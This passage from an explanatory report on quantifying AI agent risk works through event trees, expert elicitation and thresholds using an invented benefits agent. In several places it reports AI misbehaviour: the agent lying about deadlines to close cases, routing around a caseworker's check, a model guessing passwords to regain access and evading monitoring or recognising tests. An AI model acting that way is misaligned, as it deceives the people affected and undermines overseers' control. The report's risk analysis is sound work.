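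Organisations can measure agreement cheaply. Suppose two caseworkers separately rate the same 100 violations as low, medium or high, and they agree on 70. That sounds good, but if each put 20 in low, 60 in medium and 20 in high, they would agree on some by chance. The expected chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 44%. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved:

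κ = (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.46

They achieved a little under half of it. The agency should look at the violations they disagreed on and rewrite the level descriptions until the figure improves. High agreement wouldn't prove that the ratings are right, since two people can make the same mistake, but low agreement shows that at least some are wrong.

### Checking scores against what happened

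To test a score properly, an organisation would rate many systems before deployment and later check whether those with higher scores caused more harm per case handled. None of the published descriptions of the methods above reports such a test. Narayanan and Nagaraj use simulated agents. OWASP calls its limit on the effect of safeguards provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from organisations that use the method.

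Rabanser and colleagues come closest to testing whether scores predict incidents, though they looked at known failures after the event. Their three examples are an assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a city chatbot that gave illegal business advice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that in each case the developers had judged the agent capable beforehand, and no metric was designed to catch the failure. Matching a failure to a metric afterwards is much easier than predicting it, so the examples support the choice of what to measure but are weak evidence that a safety score of 0.98 means fewer incidents than one of 0.95.

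The agency can't validate a scoring method with data from one agent and three violations, but it can check its own ratings if it keeps the originals. If staff rated wrongful suspensions at 10 to 100 a year and an audit of last year's files finds about 600, they should correct the rating and ask why it was wrong.

### Violations A to C in two methods

Two of the methods can score the agency's three violations separately, so those two methods can be compared directly. Recursive Governance and Canada's assessment can't, because they give one score to the whole system. The invented yearly frequencies are 8,000 false deadlines (based on the trial), ten disclosed addresses and 100 wrongful suspensions.

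For the matrix, the agency uses its earlier severity ratings of 3, 4 and 3. It scores likelihood as 1 for less than once in ten years, 2 for up to once a year, 3 for up to ten times a year, 4 for up to 100 and 5 for more. For NVIDIA's method, it treats the false deadline as transient, fairly quick to take effect, spread evenly over the caseload and hard to detect. It treats the suspension as transient, instantaneous, random and easy to detect, because claimants complain.

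| Violation | Matrix | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| A: false deadline | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × (0.5 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 9 |
| B: disclosed address | 3 × 4 = 12 | 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 0.5) = 10 |
| C: wrongful suspension | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 12.5 |

The false deadline ranks first in the matrix and last in NVIDIA's method. Small changes in the ratings would change these rankings. With 101 wrongful suspensions a year instead of 100, C would tie with A in the matrix. In NVIDIA's method, the agency called violation B localised because only 400 files hold a protected address. An equally careful assessor could call it random, because nobody knows which of those files will produce the letter. That would raise its score from 10 to 16 and move it to the top. The matrix also scores the killing that might follow a disclosure about once in 50 years at only 5, a third of the false deadline's score.

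Before using scores to set priorities, an assessor should raise or lower each doubtful rating by one step and check whether the ranking of violations changes. If it does, as it does here, she should give managers each violation's estimated frequency and severity rating separately, with the reasons for both.

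## Modelling the path from behaviour to harm

To complete the register entry for violation B, the agency needs to know how often a disclosed address leads to an injury. It can't let injuries happen to find out, and they are probably too rare for it to estimate the rate by counting them. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for outcomes of this kind. They break the outcome into the steps that lead to it, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the estimates.

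Probabilistic risk assessment gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and the nuclear, chemical and aerospace industries have since adopted it, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025). For a nuclear power plant, assessors work out which sequences of events could damage the reactor core and how probable each one is, so that engineers know where in a sequence another safeguard would help most.

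In aviation, testing alone is not enough to show that an aircraft is safe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure. But individual parts fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates and use them to calculate the rate of these rarer failures.

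### An event tree for violation B

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each point where things could go differently. For violation B, the starting event is a draft letter that contains a claimant's protected address. Suppose the agency now has a caseworker check letters before they go out. These invented figures replace the earlier ones for violation B:

- The agent drafts such a letter in 1 case in 10,000.
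- The recipient is dangerous in 1 in 100 of those cases.
- The caseworker misses the address 1 time in 5.
- When a dangerous person receives the address, injury follows 1 time in 10.

Over 200,000 cases a year, that makes 200,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.004 injuries a year, or one in 250 years. The tree also gives a frequency for each of the other outcomes:

| What happens to the draft (invented figures) | Times a year |
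|---|---|
| The caseworker stops it | 16 |
| It reaches somebody harmless | 3.96 |
| It reaches a dangerous person, who injures nobody | 0.036 |
| It reaches a dangerous person, who injures the claimant | 0.004 |

Each row can have its own severity rating, so the register no longer has to pair the worst outcome with the frequency of the mildest. The agency should report every row, because the 0.004 alone would not show that the agent still discloses about four addresses a year, wronging a claimant each time.

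The disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000 is the least certain input. The agency's 300 test runs without a disclosure are consistent with any rate up to about 1%. At 1%, the agent would draft 2,000 such letters a year, leading to 0.4 injuries a year, a hundred times the estimate at 1 in 10,000. Reporting either injury estimate alone would mislead the agency, since the test results are consistent with both.

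Better knowledge of exposure narrows the range. If the assessor counts only the 400 files that hold a protected address, the upper limit falls from 2,000 drafts a year to 40, assuming one case per file. The upper estimate is then 40 × 1/100 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 0.008 injuries a year, only twice the original figure. The largest remaining uncertainty is probably about the recipients and what they would do, which no test of the agent can settle. Murray and colleagues point out that one of the main uses of a model like this is to find where the uncertainty lies, because that shows which further evidence would be worth gathering.

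### Linked steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. The caseworker's miss rate therefore has to be her rate for letters to dangerous people. Her average for all letters can be used instead only if the two rates are the same, and there are good reasons to expect a difference.

A former partner who wants the address may pose as a support worker, and if that deceives the agent, it may well deceive the caseworker too. If she misses the address in 4 out of 5 of these letters, the estimate rises from 0.004 to 0.016 injuries a year. A test on ordinary drafts would not reveal the problem, because dangerous recipients account for only 1 in 100 drafts and her average miss rate over all of them could still be 1 in 5. A man who goes to this much trouble may also be more likely to attack. If injury follows 3 times in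 10, the estimate is 0.048 injuries a year, or 12 times the original.

Links between steps can also reduce risk. If the agency flags the files of claimants who have fled violence, and the caseworker reads letters in those cases so carefully that she misses only 1 address in 50, the estimate falls to 0.0004. The agency can measure how often she misses an address in such cases by giving her test letters that contain one.

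The event tree also leaves out any harm that doesn't start with a letter. A fault tree includes other routes by working backwards from the outcome, here a former partner learning the address. He could get it from a letter, an e-mail, a copy of an old joint file or a member of staff on the telephone. The assessor multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen and adds the frequencies of separate routes. If staff reveal an address to a dangerous caller once in ten years, and the chance of injury is again 1 in 10, this route leads to 0.01 injuries a year, compared with 0.004 from the agent. The agency might then prevent more harm by training its telephone staff than by testing the agent again.

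### Why component failure rates do not carry over

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the method used to assess a power network doesn't work inside a modern AI model. Someone assessing a network can draw its generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but researchers can't divide an AI model into parts that each have their own failure rate. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". The model's decision rules are opaque, and developers change them with further training and new releases. The system can also find new ways to fail, including ways to meet its objective that its designers never expected.

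An agent's measured violation rate holds only for the setting it was measured in, unlike a circuit breaker's failure rate, which applies reasonably well to similar substations. A supplier's figure from one agency may therefore be far off at another.

This is a reason not to assign rates to the model's internal parts, but the agency can still use a tree. The steps outside the model, such as the caseworker's check and the post, are ordinary, and the agent can be a single step whose rate comes from tests. The tree is incomplete if the agent can act outside it. For example, if the caseworker keeps returning letters that contain addresses, the agent might put the address in a case note that both partners on an old joint claim can read. No branch covers that, and the assessor would have to check the agent's permissions for such missing branches.

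### A framework for general-purpose AI

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. Their framework comes as a spreadsheet workbook in which an assessor works from a list of hazards to a report card.

The list starts from four kinds of "aspect". For the benefits agent, examples would be:

- capabilities, such as writing a persuasive letter;
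- domain knowledge, such as knowing the benefit rules;
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as reading files and sending letters;
- impact domains, where harm ends up, such as a claimant's safety or income.

Each kind divides into groups, then single aspects, then clusters of hazards, then individual hazards. The lowest levels contain only examples, so assessors have to add the hazards of their own system. To find them, the assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest plausible level for the system while holding everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. An assessor of the benefits agent might ask what would change if it could also telephone people. She can then go through pairs of aspects, because some hazards, such as violation B, require two aspects.

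The framework separates harms of competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, from harms of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The false deadline in violation A is a harm of competence, since the agent closes the case efficiently by lying. A disclosed address is more likely to come from incompetence, if the agent misreads who should see what. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly catch incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. The two also combine, for example when a system plans well but misjudges the side effects of its plans.

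For each hazard, the assessor then describes a pathway from the system to the harm. It has six elements, which for violation B could be:

| Element | Violation B |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent can read files and write letters |
| Hazard close to the source | It puts a protected address in a letter |
| Intermediate steps | The caseworker misses it, and the letter goes out |
| Propagation operator, meaning how the risk spreads or grows | Correlation: other agencies run the same agent and make the same mistake |
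| Hazard close to the harm | A violent former partner knows where she lives |
| Terminal aspect | The claimant's physical safety |

The propagation operator is the least familiar element and probably the most useful addition to an ordinary event tree. Such a tree usually ends with one victim, but if 50 agencies buy the same agent, one fault can reach the claimants of all 50.

### Bands, assumptions and the report card

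Instead of exact probabilities, the framework uses wide bands, because there is little history to support anything finer. The severity bands cover several kinds of harm, including deaths, financial damage and damage to the environment. These are the bands for deaths:

| Severity level | Name | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
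| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The likelihood levels run from 8, for odds between 1 in 10 and certainty, down to 0. Each level from 7 to 1 covers odds ten times lower than the level above it. Level 5, for example, covers odds of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and one of its reference examples is a natural pregnancy resulting in triplets. Level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 begins at 1 in a trillion, so an event with odds of 1 in a billion has no level. This gap matters little for a benefits agent but more for the global catastrophes that the framework is also meant to cover.

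Another table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the injuries in the event tree is fatal. The 0.004 injuries over one year then become 0.0004 deaths, which is likelihood level 5 and severity level 1, and the table gives a risk level of 2. With the 1% upper bound on drafts, there are 0.04 deaths, which is likelihood level 7 and risk level 4, the highest possible at severity level 1. The agency could keep the likelihood bands but would need its own severity bands, since nearly everything its agent might do falls in or below the lowest one.

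The assessor keeps a log of the reasons for every estimate. It covers the steps of the pathway, the assumptions and why they are reasonable, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how far the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. It also records which version of the system she assessed and what access she had. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of testers who bypassed a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor should consider how closely the test conditions match the ones she is assessing, then record the result as partial evidence for that step rather than copy the 30% into the pathway.

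The agency should adopt this part of the framework first, because it lets whoever later changes the agent see which estimates no longer hold.

When a team does the assessment, its members make their estimates separately, then compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that still seems justified after the discussion. The report card then shows the highest risk level for each group of aspects and for the whole system. A separate grid shows the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. The card can also sort the results into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or the breakdown of governance.

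Taking the maximum stops many minor risks from diluting a serious one, as they can in an average. But the score then tends to rise with the effort put into the assessment. Ten assessors who write 200 scenarios will probably find a higher maximum than two who write 20, even for the same system. Comparing two report cards is fair only if the teams worked to a similar depth. The framework helps with this by giving each assessment a code that shows its depth and whether a team did it.

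Wisakanto and colleagues accept that different assessors may not arrive at exactly the same risk levels, and that estimates for events that have never happened are hard to check. Their 2025 paper describes an early test version of the workbook and leaves full case studies for later. The framework is a careful way to organise judgement, but there is no evidence yet that its risk levels predict harm.

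### Asking experts

The agency has no data on what violent people do when they learn an address, but police officers and refuge workers know more about this. Expert elicitation is a structured way to turn their knowledge into estimates, and the nuclear industry commonly uses it where data are scarce.

Murray and colleagues use a version called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the question and makes an estimate alone, so that the most senior person's estimate doesn't influence the others. The group then discusses the differences, and each expert estimates again alone. The discussion often matters because the experts have interpreted the question differently. One refuge worker may count only men with convictions as "dangerous", while another counts anyone the claimant fears.

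The experts give a best estimate and a range, which the assessor then has to pool, and the pooling method can change the answer a great deal. Suppose one expert thinks 1 in 1,000 recipients is dangerous and another thinks 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1 in 100. In the event tree, the ordinary average gives 0.02 injuries a year and the geometric mean gives 0.004.

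Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation instead of choosing a single average. A computer draws a random value for each step from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. It does the same for the other experts and pools the results. In the example, half the results would lie around 0.0004 and half around 0.04. A manager who saw both clusters would know that the experts disagree, which an average would hide.

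Simulation also handles the ranges better than multiplying the extremes. Suppose the experts think each of the tree's four probabilities could be three times higher or lower than the best estimate. Multiplying the four highest values gives 81 times the original result, but all four are unlikely to be at the top of their ranges together. If they vary independently, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and 90% of the probability inside each range, the simulation gives a 90% range from one-ninth to nine times the original result. If one cause could push several of them up together, the true range is wider.

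*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change as AI systems scored higher on two sets of test tasks. They gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between.

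The experts' confidence varied widely. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the test tasks became harder. The spread in probabilities is smaller partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. It can also be misleading for rare events. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart, but multiplying each through the same chain of steps gives results that differ by a factor of a hundred.

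For the other scenarios, SaferAI asked language models to play the experts, and a human expert checked for implausible values. The models' probabilities were close to those of the nine human experts. For quantities, the models often predicted much smaller increases, so their estimates of total risk were lower, and the gap grew as the tasks got harder. The models were also less uncertain than the human experts, especially about more capable AI. That is a reason for caution, because the human experts disagreed most about more capable AI. If an agency replaced its refuge workers with a language model, it would probably get a narrower range without learning anything more about former partners.

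In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can point to the ones they dispute.

The strongest reason for preferring numbers to phrases is that they are easier to check. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, somebody can find the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong. This bears on the difference between SaferAI and Wisakanto and colleagues. The latter worry that exact numbers suggest knowledge nobody has. A distribution with a wide range largely meets both concerns, provided readers see the range along with the middle value. If managers at the agency will remember only one number, the bands are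 safer.

### Three factors and a distribution of losses

Banks use a shorter chain to estimate losses on loans. They multiply the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the loan they would lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this for AI agents:

Expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The probability is the chance of at least one harmful action in a session. The blast radius is the extent of the spread, such as the number of records, accounts or people that the action can reach. Severity depends on how much of the harm people can undo:

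Severity given harm = magnitude × (1 − ψ), where ψ = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

For violation C, suppose the agent wrongly suspends 1 payment in 2,000, each worth £800. If the agency detects 90% of these errors in time and repairs 80% of those, ψ is 0.72 and the severity is £800 × 0.28 = £224. Each suspension affects one claimant, so the expected harm is about 11p a case, or £22,400 a year. Without any repair, the annual harm would be £80,000.

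For violation B, ψ is close to zero because disclosing an address to a former partner cannot be undone. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when harm is irreversible, only prevention can satisfy a strict limit on the worst outcomes, however much detection and repair is added. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That would be true if the agent sent e-mails by itself, but the agency's caseworker reads each letter before it is sent, so her check can still prevent the harm.

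The comparison with loans is weaker for long sessions because a borrower defaults once, while an agent can do harm many times before anybody checks. The probability of at least one harmful action can't exceed 1, however many there are. If an agent averages five harmful actions per session and the severity estimate covers only one, the formula understates the harm about fivefold.

The three factors also tend to rise together. One attack can make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the people monitoring the agent, and give the agent access to more accounts. Bankers call a similar pattern wrong-way risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the three averages. Attacks occurred in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the agency could not use 2.1 to correct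 its own figures, but the simulation does show that measuring each factor separately on ordinary days can miss most of the danger.

Nagaraj and Lee also doubt that a formula built on stable default rates suits AI agents. Banks can look up how often borrowers with a given rating have defaulted, but there is no such stable record for harmful actions by agents. Nagaraj and Lee therefore prefer the loss distribution approach, which banks use for operational losses such as fraud and system failures. It uses one probability distribution for the number of harmful events in a year and another for the size of each event, with some chance of a very large one. A computer simulates thousands of years, drawing a number of events for each year and a size for each event, then adding up the sizes. The result is a distribution of yearly losses that includes the bad years as well as the average.

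The faulty update shows why the spread matters. Independent mistakes and a 1 in 10 chance of a bad update can both average 100 wrongful suspensions a year. In the worst year out of 20, independent mistakes suspend about 117 claimants and cost them £94,000, while a bad update suspends 1,000 and costs them £800,000. An agency that had budgeted money and staff for the average year could correct the 117 suspensions but would leave most of the 1,000 claimants without their rent.

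The method still needs somebody to supply both distributions, and data are scarcest for the large, rare events that matter most. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such inputs from real deployments the central open problem. The agency can start estimating the 1 in 10 figure by asking the supplier how many updates it has released and how many it had to withdraw.

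## When a risk is acceptable

From an event tree and a distribution of losses, the benefits agency can estimate roughly how often its agent will harm people and how badly, but it still has to decide whether the agent should go on writing letters. In the tree, disclosed addresses lead to 0.004 injuries a year and, if 1 in 10 injuries is fatal, to 0.0004 deaths. The calculation doesn't show whether 0.0004 deaths a year is too many. Organisations usually decide by comparing the estimate with a fixed limit, by reducing the risk until further reduction costs too much, by comparing the risk with that of existing human practice, or by asking a senior person to sign off on it.

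### From an estimate to a decision

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before somebody has to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes examples from other industries. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. If the 0.0004 expected deaths are spread evenly across the 400 claimants with protected addresses, each has a risk of 1 in a million, which is exactly the lower limit. But the agency's own threshold is one expected disclosure a year, above which it planned to take the protected files away from the agent. It expects about four, even with a caseworker checking letters.

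A limit also needs a defined scope. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Without a combined limit, anyone can meet the separate limits by dividing the risk into more categories. If the agency allowed one disclosure a year by letter, one by e-mail and one by case note, it would be allowing three a year in total.

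Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set limits on acceptable risk by looking at risks people already take, such as driving, by copying limits from another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, which may be why so many share the limit of 1 in a million a year for one person's death. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An agency that copied a limit from another field would also be adopting the political choice behind it.

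Many industries set two limits on risk and require any risk between them to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a standard that comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An organisation has done enough when the cost of further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Suppose caseworkers could handle the 400 protected files by hand for £50,000 a year. That would prevent four disclosures, which the agency earlier priced at £10,000 each. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject the change, because £50,000 is more than £40,000. Under ALARP the agency would have to make it, because a cost 1.25 times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. Critics say the standard can stifle innovation and is vague. It is vague, because it doesn't define how high the ratio must be, and it's unclear whether five would be enough.

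Comparing the agent with current practice can give another answer. If caseworkers used to send out six protected addresses a year (an invented figure), the agent's four would be an improvement, even though that is over the agency's limit. This approach stops an organisation from rejecting a new system for faults the old one has too. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating any difference in absolute numbers, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They also point out that the baseline is often unclear for AI. If developers count their competitors' systems as part of the existing risk, each can justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

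Leadership sign-off settles who decides, but not what risk is acceptable, and its value depends on who can refuse approval. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how Anthropic approved a model in February 2026. One internal team tested it, another criticised the tests, the results went to an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive then decided "whatever he wants". That is an outsider's sarcastic summary, but leaving the final decision to the person who most wants to launch is a common weakness. The agency could reduce it by requiring a second signature from somebody whose targets don't depend on the agent.

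### Numerical limits for frontier AI

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI, mostly use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a known weapon, that requires extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues compare these with risk thresholds, which directly set how much harm is too much, for example by limiting how much a model may increase the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

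One argument for risk thresholds is that a capability is only a proxy for harm. A dangerous capability may do little damage if few people want to use it or society has good defences. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also let a company spend consistently on protection against different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Setting the limit before estimating the risk, as with the criteria in ISO 31000, makes it harder to excuse a high estimate afterwards.

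The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the outcomes that matter most are rare and severe. General-purpose models also have more uses than their developers can foresee, and people disagree about how much weight to give a life, a future generation or an uncertain danger. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

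A fixed limit also gives people a reason to estimate low. If the agency's range for disclosures ran from 0.5 to 10 a year, a manager who wanted to keep the agent could justify an estimate of 0.9 and stay under the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that different assessors estimate different steps so that no single assessor controls the total.

They conclude that risk thresholds should "inform, but not determine" decisions. Companies should set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Exceeding a risk threshold could still require fixed steps, such as telling the board or running more tests. This approach is sensible, and the agency could use its limit in the same way until it has better figures.

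However, one of their premises, that capability tests give much less uncertain results than risk estimates, has weakened since 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the developer's account of how it tested the model, suggests that the gap has narrowed. Anthropic used to require a model to fail a set of research tasks before counting it as safely below the threshold for automating AI research. Opus 5 beat the best human performance on all but two, so the tasks no longer provide that reassurance. Anthropic now relies mostly on its staff's experience of using the model and on measures of how fast its own research is moving.

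Anthropic's decision on novel chemical and biological weapons also involved considerable judgement. Opus 5 did about as well on automated tests as Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model. To show that Opus 5 was less capable overall, Anthropic cited a harmless protein-design exercise with a 24-hour limit and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 produced all 30, while two runs of Opus 5 produced 17 and none. The conclusion may well be right, but three runs are weak evidence for it.

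### The tiers in the EU's code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar route. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, and names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

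For each risk, a company that signs must define a series of tiers based on the model's capabilities. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached all of them yet, so that the company knows in advance what would change its assessment. Before going ahead, the company must explain why the risk is acceptable at the model's tier, allowing a margin for error.

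The code doesn't specify what number or probability of deaths would be unacceptable. Each company chooses its own tiers, which allows for differences between models but makes it hard to compare what two companies call acceptable. Tiers based on capability alone would hardly help with something like the benefits agent, because it can already write a letter containing an address and the agency needs to know how often it does so. The permission to include propensities would matter more to the agency than the rest of the scheme.

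### What companies say they will tolerate

Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 and looked for a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

None of the companies stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity, and several described only severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't give the probability it would accept. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and set no tolerance for loss of control. Without a stated probability, a company that accepts a one-in-a-million chance of disaster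 could have the same threshold as one that accepts a one-in-ten chance.

No company documented how it would choose a risk tolerance, and almost none earned any points for seeking outside or public advice on the choice. No company published probability and severity scores for its models of how harm might happen. Cohere, which ranked last overall, had the clearest process for prioritizing the most likely and most severe harms. It rated harms from low to very high but did not rate particular scenarios.

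The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks also let each company judge its safeguards partly against what other developers were doing, so the risk it would tolerate depended partly on its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, its own model would add little risk. Koessler and colleagues had described this baseline problem a year earlier.

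The low scores need careful interpretation. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. They scored whether a process existed, not whether it was good, and they chose a deliberately demanding standard. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has replaced the policy they assessed. But the finding about tolerance hardly depends on the scoring, because a reader can check whether a document contains a probability.

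### What "very low" means

Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, in words. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, put the risk at "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low, but higher than" for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to "low" on 1 September, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept it at "low" three weeks later.

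The Opus 5 rating covers only significantly harmful outcomes that a model's misaligned actions substantially enable. The underlying worry is that a model with wide access and some skill at hiding its actions could make a later global catastrophe more likely. Smaller misconduct barely affects the rating. Anthropic's monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions, and occasionally trying to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs. An early version that had been logged out of a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic noted that the model was trying to finish its task, and did not consider such acts a significant risk of the kind it was rating.

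The benefits agency would have to take rare misbehavior more seriously. If its agent handled 200,000 cases a year, produced 20 outputs per case, and misbehaved in 1 in 10,000 outputs, it would misbehave 400 times a year. The real rate could be far lower in clerical work, or higher, and a "very low" rating for catastrophic risk would be compatible with either.

Much of the evidence for the Opus 5 verdict is comparative. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low, and that its tendencies were no more worrying. Anthropic's monitoring found no malicious acts or long-term deception. In tests of acting covertly, Opus 5 escaped notice more often than some recent models and less often than Mythos Preview. It also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, which Anthropic tried to counter by using real code and working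 environments. This is good evidence that Opus 5 was not much worse than its predecessors, but weaker evidence of how risky those predecessors were.

Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents. The rating therefore reflects how much the company knows as well as how likely it thinks the harm is, and a reader can't tell whether the estimated probability rose or only the uncertainty about it. Giving a probability range and grading the evidence behind it would separate the two.

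The Opus 5 card gives no number for "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the fullest argument for the current "low", based on a chain of claims whose likelihoods are given in words. Two of these claims are that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If a reader takes these to mean 1% and 70%, the chance that such a model exists and its harm isn't mitigated is 0.3%. Another reader could accept the same wording but take it to mean 10% and 55%, which gives 4.5%, a figure 15 times higher.

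The "very unlikely" rating rests on four weaker claims, each rated "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Four independent reasons for doubt can combine into a strong one. But if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the report lists among its limitations, both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models would be weaker evidence.

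Outsiders have begun to check these verdicts. On 20 October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Such a review can test whether an argument follows from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is accurate. METR agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), METR and Frontier Design, another outside group, also tested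 the model before its release.

### Trading likelihood against severity

Multiplying likelihood by severity allows a low probability to offset a grave outcome, and benefits to some people to offset harm to others, though neither trade-off is obviously fair.

One objection is that some wrongs can't be justified by any benefit to other people. Suppose the agent's false deadlines clear so many cases that the other 192,000 claimants get their money a week sooner. The total time saved could easily outweigh 8,000 lies, most of which harm nobody. But the agency owes each claimant the truth, and paying others sooner doesn't release it from that duty.

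An organisation can refuse ever to choose a wrong, such as a policy of lying, while accepting that some errors will slip through despite reasonable care. An agency that refused even to risk a wrong could not send letters at all, since human caseworkers get deadlines wrong too. Before the trial, the false deadlines were an unforeseen fault and so an acceptable risk. Once the agency has measured them at 4% and leaves the agent running because cases close faster, it has in effect adopted a policy of lying, whatever the benefit to everyone else.

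Averages also leave out who bears a risk and whether they agreed to it, an objection the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has long raised against risk analysis. In his example, a factory has a gas leak. It can send in a repairman to fix the leak, with a 90% chance that he dies, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10. Minimising expected deaths therefore means sending the repairman in, whether or not he agrees.

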